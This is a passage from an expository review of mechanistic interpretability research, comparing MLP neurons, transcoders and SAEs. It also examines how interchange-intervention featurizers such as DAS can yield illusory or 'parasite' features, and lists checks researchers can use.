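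They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, all but "state", this changed the model's top answer in the way the group's label suggested. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 questions of this type, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital.

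The experiment shows that individual neurons can stand for steps in a model's reasoning, but not that the whole circuit is readable. The 23 neurons were chosen for their descriptions and make up less than a tenth of the circuit's 257. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Transcoders and the neurons inside them

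Recent work on circuits often uses transcoders instead of SAEs. A transcoder has the same two layers as an SAE, but it receives an MLP block's *input* x and learns to predict the block's *output*:

MLP(x) ≈ W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec,

with only a few features active at a time. Each feature therefore works like an MLP neuron, reading one direction from the residual stream and writing another back. The hope is that a much larger set of sparsely active features will each do something easier to understand.

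*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares transcoders and SAEs on a model built so that every MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors, one for each active neuron. The transcoder's vectors had a 53 per cent higher average cosine similarity to the true ones than those of an SAE trained on the output. This makes sense because the SAE is trained only on the sum, while the transcoder's training also uses the input that determines which neurons fire. In this test, though, the correct features are the neurons themselves, which anyone could have read directly from the model.

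Something similar seems to happen in ordinary language models. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder features are close copies of individual neurons. They call a feature a *neuron feature* if its read and write directions each have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the corresponding directions of the same neuron. They treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign, because its positive and negative activations can mean different things.

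They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. With a threshold of 0.7, neuron features made up 14 to 59 per cent of all feature activations in the second half of the model, and more than half in seven of the transcoders. The share depends on the threshold and the layer. With a threshold of 0.6, at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, it ranged from 38 to 83 per cent.

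The earlier *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared the features of a transcoder for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B with the layer's neurons, and found few close matches. For 66 per cent of the features, no neuron wrote in a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.3 or more, and only 3 per cent had a match above 0.9. These figures may seem to conflict with the larger shares above, but they count features in the dictionary, while the larger shares count activations. Neuron features are also a minority of the dictionary in Shabalin and Piotrowski's results, but they fire on average more than ten times as often as other features.

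Ye and colleagues suggest that the remaining features may be simpler parts of neurons that the transcoder separated, or features it created that the model doesn't have. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for evidence in three ways.

One experiment compared pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their random seed, trained on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 reappeared in the other run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, 22,000 reappeared, of which 10,500 were neuron features. Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only roughly doubled the number of reproducible features, to not much more than the 20,480 units the layer has when each neuron is counted twice.

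The claim that only neuron features are stable holds for some ways of training a transcoder, but not for JumpReLU transcoders. In a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features, about 67,000 reappeared. Only 13,000 of the 262,000 were neuron features, so most of the features that reappeared were not. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what these other features are.

They also compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP block, the matrices that describe how each responds to small changes in its input. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the two Jacobians had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Neuron features alone reached the same figure, while all other features together reached only about 0.05. This suggests that the other features reproduce the block's outputs without computing them in the same way, although the comparison only tests small changes, not the larger ones made in interventions.

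Finally, they started training the transcoder from the neurons' directions instead of random ones. The share of features that read a direction similar to a neuron's (cosine similarity above 0.5) rose from 11 to 92 per cent, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster. The training loss therefore does not determine whether features should resemble neurons.

Neuron features also appear in the addition calculation described earlier, which Feucht and colleagues traced to 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Shabalin and Piotrowski found features matching these neurons in three transcoders, and removing the features' contributions reduced the model's addition accuracy from 94 to 31 per cent. A researcher using only transcoders would have found largely the same mechanism.

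### Predicting the output and rebuilding the activations

Neurons in these models are rarely exactly zero, so they need a cutoff before they can give a sparse explanation. The usual cutoff keeps only the k largest activations at each token, as in a TopK SAE. Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced a model's MLP blocks with either these thresholded neurons or transcoders. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original (the KL divergence) and how accurately each method rebuilt the blocks' outputs.

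In Gemma 3 4B, thresholded neurons alone did badly at both reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added a trained linear map to correct the neurons' combined output, the predictions stayed closer to the original model's than they did with transcoders, although transcoders still reconstructed activations better. This supports a concern raised earlier about SAEs, that reconstructing activations accurately is not the same as preserving the information the model uses.

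However, the comparison was biased towards neurons because the linear map was trained partly to reduce KL divergence, the measure on which neurons won, and the transcoders had no such correction. Neurons were also not better for every kind of circuit analysis. Graphs of how features influence each other and the output were more complete with the GemmaScope transcoders than with the same number of active neurons, but TopK transcoders did not have this advantage.

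### Detecting concepts

Ye and colleagues ran a wider set of tests, using a public benchmark for SAEs. These are some of the results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| Units | Detection score | Probing accuracy | Absorption (lower is better) | Variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE features | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| Transcoder features | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| All MLP neurons | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
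| Ten most active neurons | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Neurons in an untrained network | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Keeping only the ten most active neurons at each token raises the neurons' detection score nearly to that of SAEs, which suggests that neurons score worse partly because their many weak activations are hard to describe. But this also discards most of the block's output and makes probing less accurate.

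The untrained network in the last row gets a probing accuracy of 0.80 and almost no absorption, so units can do well on both tests without being meaningful. The low absorption of MLP neurons is therefore weaker evidence in their favour than it looks.

In a small blind test, one of the researchers looked at 50 units of each kind and found a clear pattern in 14 of the neurons, 18 of the thresholded neurons, 15 of the SAE features and 27 of the transcoder features. Most of the transcoder's advantage came from features that respond to superficial patterns, such as a particular word. Each kind had a similar number of units that respond to broader concepts, between 8 and 11.

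Sparse probing tests whether a few units are enough to detect a concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They trained one set of probes on the most relevant SAE features and another on the full activation vector, using ordinary methods such as logistic regression for the second set. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best probe twice, once with the SAE probes among the candidates and once without them.

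Under normal conditions, SAE probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them slightly lowered overall performance. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to do better in harder conditions, where features that already match concepts should make learning easier. But there was no average gain with little training data or unbalanced classes, and logistic regression did better when some labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data. These results count against SAEs as detectors, but they don't show that a few neurons would do as well, because the ordinary probes used the whole vector.

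Shabalin and Piotrowski filled this gap by running the same tasks with MLP neurons and transcoders. They measured AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. When each probe used a single unit, neurons scored higher than transcoder features in all eight models. The differences ranged from 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B (0.856 against 0.845) to 0.07 in Gemma 2 2B (0.851 against 0.780).

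### Where learned features still have an advantage

A good probing score can hide the fact that no neuron represents the concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed this with 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". The probes had to distinguish text containing the pair from text containing only one of the words, using units from the first six layers. Neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, which sounds nearly perfect. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski looked up the text on which the best unit for each pair fired most strongly, the pair itself was almost never there:

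| Model | Units | Strongest example contains the pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | MLP neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | GemmaScope transcoder | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | MLP neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | TopK transcoder | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Matryoshka transcoder | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | neurons in expert blocks | 20.1% |

Both results can be true of a neuron whose activation is 3 on "social security", 1 on text with only one of the words and 10 on something unrelated. It separates the test examples perfectly, although its strongest activations have nothing to do with the phrase. Neurons could do well on some of the 113 probing tasks in the same way, so their slightly better results there do not show that they represent the concepts better.

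The Qwen results show that whether a transcoder has features for rare concepts depends heavily on how it is trained. The last row suggests that neurons may also become more specific when a model has more of them. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which splits its MLP layers into many smaller blocks and uses only a few for each token. It has about 90,000 neurons in the expert blocks of each layer, compared with 10,240 MLP neurons per layer in Gemma 3 4B.

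Transcoder features also do better than neurons on weaker activations. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 saw ten pieces of text for each of two units and had to decide which unit another piece belonged to. Neurons and transcoder features did about equally well when the examples came only from the strongest activations, but the neurons' scores fell noticeably more when the examples came from the whole range. Many neurons therefore seem to be interpretable at their strongest activations and polysemantic at weaker ones.

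A transcoder can sometimes separate these meanings by combining neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 are active, and none of them is specific to the colour. The transcoder has features that are specific to red, each combining two to four neurons. This example does not show whether the model itself uses "red" as a unit.

Neurons may also not be enough in early layers. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's circuits, neuron features made up at most 33 per cent of the nodes in the first third of the model, but at least 40 per cent in the last third for every transcoder except one. They suggest that neurons in early layers may be more polysemantic, which would fit the results on word pairs. However, the number of neuron features in early layers also depends on how the transcoder was initialised, so a low share does not prove that the transcoder's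 other features are the right ones.

The residual stream has no MLP neurons. A circuit of MLP neurons can describe what each MLP block adds to the stream, but changing which country the model associates with a city at one point in the stream requires coordinates for the combined vector. This is the strongest remaining reason to learn new coordinates, but it favours learned rotations more than SAEs, because SAE features usually did worse than the stream's own entries in the swapping experiments.

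## Does a successful featurizer show what the model actually uses?

Learned rotations did best in the swapping experiments, but they were also trained on the outcome those experiments measure. Gradient descent can find any coordinates whose swap produces the predicted answer. These may be the coordinates where the model stores the concept, or they may let the experimenter change the output through a mechanism the model never uses by itself. IIA alone does not distinguish the two. How often training finds the second kind depends on the network's size and how much freedom the featurizer has.

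### Rotations of untrained networks

An untrained network is a useful control because it cannot have learned any algorithm. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights. These networks get hierarchical equality right only half of the time, the same as guessing. Each input had 16 numbers, four per object, and they varied the width of the hidden layer. DAS could not raise the IIA at all in small networks, but it did once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input.

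The likely reason is that each hidden neuron in a random network computes an arbitrary function of the objects and shifts the output by an arbitrary amount. With enough neurons, one combination will by chance track whether the first two objects match, and another will push the output towards True. DAS can search these combinations for a subspace that does both.

Geiger and colleagues take the experiment as a sign that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. The results for small networks support that conclusion better than the results for wide ones. The trained networks in their paper had only 16 or 32 neurons per layer, so the perfect scores on hierarchical equality probably reflect structure the networks had learned. It is harder to say whether a language model's 4,096-entry vector counts as wide, because the model's inputs are also much richer. The random-rotation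 baseline in the Alpaca experiment does not settle this, because that rotation was not trained. A stricter baseline would train DAS on an untrained copy of the same model.

### Waking a dormant direction

A featurizer can also succeed on a trained network without finding a direction the model uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap along a single direction works only if the two inputs have different values along it and changing the value affects the output. A direction can get the first property from a *causally disconnected* direction, which separates the inputs but has no effect on anything later. It can get the second from an unrelated *dormant* direction, which has the same value on all normal inputs but would change the output if something moved it.

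Their smallest example is a network with one input x and three hidden neurons:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3

The output is always x, and h3 carries it there. The first neuron also holds x, but its outgoing weight is zero. The second has an outgoing weight of 2, but it is always zero. Take a base input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 5, so a successful swap should make the network output 5:

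| Direction swapped | New hidden vector | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| the diagonal between h1 and h2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap succeeds even though h3 keeps its old value. The inputs differ along the diagonal because they differ in h1. Writing that difference back along the diagonal adds 2 to h1, which doesn't affect the output, and 2 to h2, which raises the output by 4.

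In GPT-2 small, each MLP block turns 3,072 neurons into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space have no effect on the block's output. Some directions in that space will still correlate with the concept the researcher is looking for. Makelov and colleagues argue that a shortcut probably exists in every MLP layer between two components that pass a concept along the residual stream.

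Makelov and colleagues looked for one in the task described earlier, in which GPT-2 reads about Mary and John, then about John giving something away, and has to name Mary as the recipient. The variable is whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. Earlier work had traced this information by hand and found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write it to the residual stream, heads in layers 9 to 11 read it, and the MLP block in layer 8 does not contribute significantly. The researchers nevertheless trained DAS to find one direction in that block's neuron activations and another in the residual stream just after it.

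They measured what percentage of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. At 100 per cent, the model gives both names equal probability. Above that, it gives the wrong name a higher probability, which is the aim of the swap.

| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All MLP neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
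| The part of it that the output weights can read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping the activations of all the MLP neurons doesn't reduce the model's preference, but swapping them only along the DAS direction removes almost half of it. This is what we would expect if the effect came from a dormant direction. Swapping the whole vector leaves the dormant direction at its usual value, since the new activations come from a real input, while swapping along the DAS direction gives it an unusual one. Most of the effect also disappears when the swap uses only the part of the DAS direction that can affect the block's output through its output weights.

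The residual stream result looks sound by comparison. Without using DAS, Makelov and colleagues also derived a direction there from how the later heads divide their attention between the two names. Swapping along that direction removed 111.5 per cent of the preference.

The same mechanism may explain why fact editing can work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. In fact editing, researchers change one fact in a model by making a small (rank-one) change to an MLP weight matrix. Makelov and colleagues show that a swap along one direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit, so an edit could succeed by using a dormant direction.

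### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the result an interpretability illusion. Several of the people who developed DAS rejected that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They argue that the result reflects an ordinary property of distributed representations. The directions along which activations vary need not be the same as those that affect the output of the next weights, so a good representation can lie partly in directions that have no effect on that output.

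To show this, they apply the test to h3, which both sides accept as the real carrier of x in the small network. The output changes only when the activations move along (0, 2, 1), and the component of h3's direction along that line is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using that component in the swap formula gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so h3 would fail the test.

This argument depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) at a length below 1, although the swap formula assumes a direction of length 1. After rescaling, the swap gives the hidden vector (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so h3 passes. A footnote in the reply predicts that rescaling would make h3 do even worse, but it makes h3 do better. The diagonal direction now passes as well, because the network has only one output and the readable part of almost any direction is therefore the same line. The example is too small to show whether the test works.

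It is also ambiguous because, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, one can rotate the hidden layer so that the diagonal becomes the carrier and other directions become the disconnected and dormant pair. They reply that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with entries of the residual stream, which are separate parts of the network. This seems a good reason to treat the MLP direction differently from the residual stream direction, though it relies on the architecture's division into parts.

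Wu and colleagues make a stronger case against the evidence from real models. They interpret an IIA of about 4 per cent as a failure to find anything, since their own studies regularly reach far higher values. They also object that the share of preference removed can be misleading. If a model gives the right name a probability of 50.5 per cent and a swap lowers it to 50.25, the swap removes about half of the preference but barely changes the model's output. But GPT-2 starts with odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, and removing 47 per cent of the preference lowers them to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually share a task like this one, so three such shifts together would change the answer.

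Makelov and colleagues' second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, is weaker. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that this risks overfitting, and that the direction may only make the model return one particular answer.

The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they got an IIA of about 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP neurons. Anyone who requires a high IIA and checks whether swapping the whole component also works would have rejected the MLP direction without deciding whether it was an illusion.

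### What nonlinear featurizers gain and lose

A rotation cannot isolate every concept. Suppose a model represents the month as the angle of a vector in a plane, and its certainty about the month as the vector's length. January with certainty 2 is (2, 0), and April with certainty 1 is (0, 1). Copying only the month from the second input to the first should give (0, 2). Copying both coordinates gives (0, 1), which also changes the certainty, and copying a single coordinate, under any rotation, fails for some pairs of inputs. If the featurizer instead converts the vector to an angle and a length, copying the angle gives (0, 2).

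There is growing evidence that networks store some concepts in nonlinear ways, so it makes sense to want featurizers that can find them. But how much freedom should such a featurizer have? Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit, the answer to every question becomes yes. Their theorem covers any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

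1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts of finite length are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activation vector at any layer.
3. At every layer, there is some activation vector that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, some invertible function always makes every interchange intervention give the result that the algorithm predicts. The function can act roughly as a lookup table. Each input has its own activation vector, so the function can place the value of the causal variable in the chosen coordinates and everything else in the rest. After a swap, its inverse can turn the new combination into a vector that leads to the predicted output. The third condition guarantees that such a vector exists. The featurizer then performs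 the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network.

The conditions are fairly mild. For example, the second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding. However, the theorem only shows that the function exists. Finding it could require complete knowledge of the network, and Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as an extreme form of overfitting.

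They therefore tested what training finds in practice, using reversible networks as featurizers. A layer splits a vector into halves a and b, then replaces a with a + F(b), where F can be a small neural network. Subtracting F(b) undoes the step exactly, so the featurizer stays invertible however complicated F is.

On the hierarchical equality task, rotations gave much lower IIAs in the third layer than in the first, as in the original DAS study. With the nonlinear featurizer, the IIA for the equality variables was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer gave evidence about where the network computes them. The most complex featurizer reached an IIA of over 80 per cent even in networks with random weights.

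The results for language models were more extreme. On the name task, nonlinear featurizers reached 100 per cent accuracy in Pythia models with random weights, at every size from 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models don't learn this task even when fully trained, but featurizers could still align the trained versions with the algorithm, though less accurately. The fifth condition of the theorem therefore seems unnecessary in practice.

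The largest model begins to learn the task at around step 3,000 of its training. An eight-layer featurizer had an almost perfect IIA at every step, even before training started, while the IIA of rotations rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. Rotations therefore looked better, but Sutter and colleagues say that they cannot formally justify concluding that rotations measure something real. The IIA of rotations also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that the rotations had learned part of the task themselves.

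The two nonlinear entries to the 2025 shared task described earlier need to be read with this in mind. The simpler one only passes the rotated features through tanh, which squashes every value into the range from −1 to 1, and it raised the continent score in Llama-3.1 from 75 to 84. The other adds an MLP before the tanh, which makes it more flexible, but it scored 83 on continent and matched the simpler one on country and language.

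If flexibility alone explained the gains, the second entry should have gained more, although it used the MLP only during training. The tanh version also failed to improve on DAS for the carry, which an unrestricted featurizer should be able to find in any model. These entries are therefore far from the unlimited functions in the theorem. That doesn't show that the model uses their features, and Arad and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason to ask for more validation. The obvious control is to train the same featurizers on a copy of Llama-3.1 with random weights.

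### Parasite features

Linear featurizers have this problem too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are" and has one extra neuron. The neuron is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, but it has no outgoing weights. The model therefore behaves exactly as it would without the neuron, and gender has no influence on whether it writes "is" or "are", yet a featurizer can still make it look as if gender does.

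The activation vector can be written as (gender, number), where the model produces "is" when the second coordinate is negative and "are" when it is positive. "The man next to the counter" is (−1, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" is (1, −1), so both call for "is". Under the absurd hypothesis that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are", swapping the woman's gender into the sentence about the man should produce "are".

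A rotation has to read and write along the same direction. Along the diagonal, the swap adds (1, 1) to the base, which gives (0, 0), a vector that favors neither verb. A general invertible matrix can read along the gender axis and write along the diagonal. The swap then adds (2, 2), which gives (1, 1), and the model writes "are", so the hypothesis appears to be true. A rotation can do the same if the gender values are further apart. If they are −3 and 3, swapping along the diagonal takes the man's vector from (−3, −1) to (0, 2), and the model again writes "are".

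Sutter and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose one direction separates two classes of input, and moving far enough either way along another direction determines the output. If the gap between the classes is large enough compared with the spread within each class and the distance to be moved along the second direction, some invertible linear map makes every swap succeed. This holds even if the two directions are perpendicular and the model never connects them. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions. The gap between the classes has to be larger than the distance to be moved, because a rotation cannot amplify a difference.

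They call such a link a parasite feature. Unlike the shortcuts of Makelov and colleagues, it needs neither a direction that the rest of the network ignores nor one that is normally dormant. The gender direction may matter for choosing pronouns, and the number direction is active in ordinary sentences. The swapped vector may therefore look much like one the model produces by itself, so checking for unusual activation vectors might not reveal the problem.

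The experiments use a featurizer with only slightly more freedom than DAS. It rotates the activation vector, applies an invertible 2 × 2 matrix to the first two coordinates, and swaps the first coordinate. In Pythia-1B, this featurizer found a strong effect of gender on verb number in held-out sentences, while plain rotations found a weaker one. In GPT-2 Medium, plain rotations did as well as the more flexible featurizer, and in the best layer they shifted the odds between the two verb forms by a factor of about 13. So ordinary DAS has the same problem, at least in that model.

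Nobody would seriously propose that gender controls verb number, so this parasite is harmless. The carry in two-digit addition is more worrying, because it is a plausible hypothesis and the MIB benchmark includes it. Plain rotations had failed to isolate the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, but the slightly freer featurizer succeeded in layer 20. Three further tests suggest that this featurizer did not find a carry the model uses.

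First, Sutter and colleagues trained the same featurizer so that changing the carry by one would change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. These effects are arithmetically wrong, but the featurizer produced them at least 96.6 per cent of the time for every number they tried.

They then moved prompts to different points in the plane and recorded how the answer changed. The direction that separated inputs with a carry from inputs without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. They repeated the test on ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does compute. In that case, the two directions were not perpendicular, and the prompts lay in the regions that produced the matching verb forms.

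Removing the featurizer's plane from the activation vector lowered accuracy on two-digit addition from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing a random plane left accuracy at 99.12 per cent on average, so the model barely depends on the plane that the featurizer found.

The last test is weaker evidence on its own than it seems, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. The answers that changed by 7 are stronger evidence. Llama-3.1-8B could still represent a carry nonlinearly, but these results show that a featurizer can pass the swapping test almost perfectly without finding a carry.

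### Do the same doubts apply to SAEs?

SAE training doesn't measure how swaps affect the output, so it cannot directly reward a parasite. But an SAE feature can read along one direction and write along another, and this same property makes parasites easier to learn with a general linear map than with a rotation.

The reconstruction error limits that freedom. Suppose a feature reads gender and writes along the diagonal between gender and number. If the activation vector is (1, 0), the feature's best reconstruction on its own is (0.5, 0.5), which leaves a squared error of 0.5. A feature that writes along the gender axis leaves no error. The SAE should therefore merge two directions only if they tend to occur together in the training data, as France and Europe do. Sutter and colleagues suggest that SAEs could produce parasites in this way and compare the process to absorption, but they have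 not tested the idea.

Detection scores would not catch such a feature, because they depend only on when it fires. Even if a description accurately captures when a feature fires, changing the feature may not change the concept described. The most suspect features are those whose encoder and decoder directions are almost unrelated, a mismatch that Brzozowski and Chung's training method prevents.

Removing features tests whether the model depends on them, and the results from 2026 are mixed. Switching off the unstable features in Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs did little damage, so a dictionary can contain many features that the model hardly depends on. But Llama-3.1-8B lost most of its accuracy on addition when Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the transcoder features that match its addition neurons. This result contrasts sharply with the one for the supposed carry plane in the same model, although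 the two experiments removed different amounts from different places.

When a removal does little damage, the result is harder to interpret for an SAE than for a rotation. Removing a plane from an activation vector removes everything the vector holds in that plane. Switching off an SAE feature removes only that feature's contribution to the reconstruction. Other features may hold the same concept because of splitting or absorption, and some of it may be in the reconstruction error. A model can therefore rely on a concept even when switching off the feature named after it does little damage.

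### Checks that researchers can use

**Removing the feature** takes little effort and needs no new hypothesis. If the model uses a variable to solve a task, removing the subspace thought to encode it should make the model worse at that task, and clearly worse than removing a random subspace of the same size would. This check exposed the problem with the carry plane. It does not apply when the model does not perform the hypothesised task, as with gender and verb number. Backup components can also hide the damage.

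**Testing on new inputs** reveals which featurizers have memorised their training data, provided the inputs are different enough from that data. The nonlinear featurizers in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* did well on unseen sentences about familiar names, but their IIA was low when the names had not occurred in training.

But parasites can pass this check. In another experiment in *Parasite Features*, the prompts were short reviews such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", and the featurizer had to make the model's verdict depend on whether the subject was food or entertainment. None of the nouns and adjectives in the test had appeared in training, yet the swap multiplied the odds of the intended verdict over the other one by 37. The distinction between food and entertainment and the direction that controls the verdict are both real and carry over to new words, but the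 link between them is false.

**Training the featurizer on a network with random weights** shows how much of its score comes from the featurizer itself. Both runs need the same architecture, training data and search over layers. If the score on the random network is high, the original score is weak evidence of what the trained model uses. A low score is less conclusive, because a parasite can depend on a steering direction that exists only once the network has been trained.

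**Training on a false hypothesis** partly fills that gap because it uses the trained model itself. The experiment that replaced 10 with other numbers is a good template because it keeps the same inputs and changes only what the swap is supposed to do. If the featurizer succeeds just as well with a hypothesis that cannot be true, its success with the plausible one is not evidence. Geiger and colleagues' original study includes a version of this check, and DAS failed to find the identity of the first object.

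**Using a less expressive featurizer** leaves fewer shortcuts. A researcher can start with neurons, then try a rotation with few dimensions, and allow a general linear or nonlinear map only if the simpler ones fail. Each step should raise IIA on the trained model without a matching rise on the controls. However, simple featurizers will miss concepts with a more complicated geometry, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in IIA justifies.
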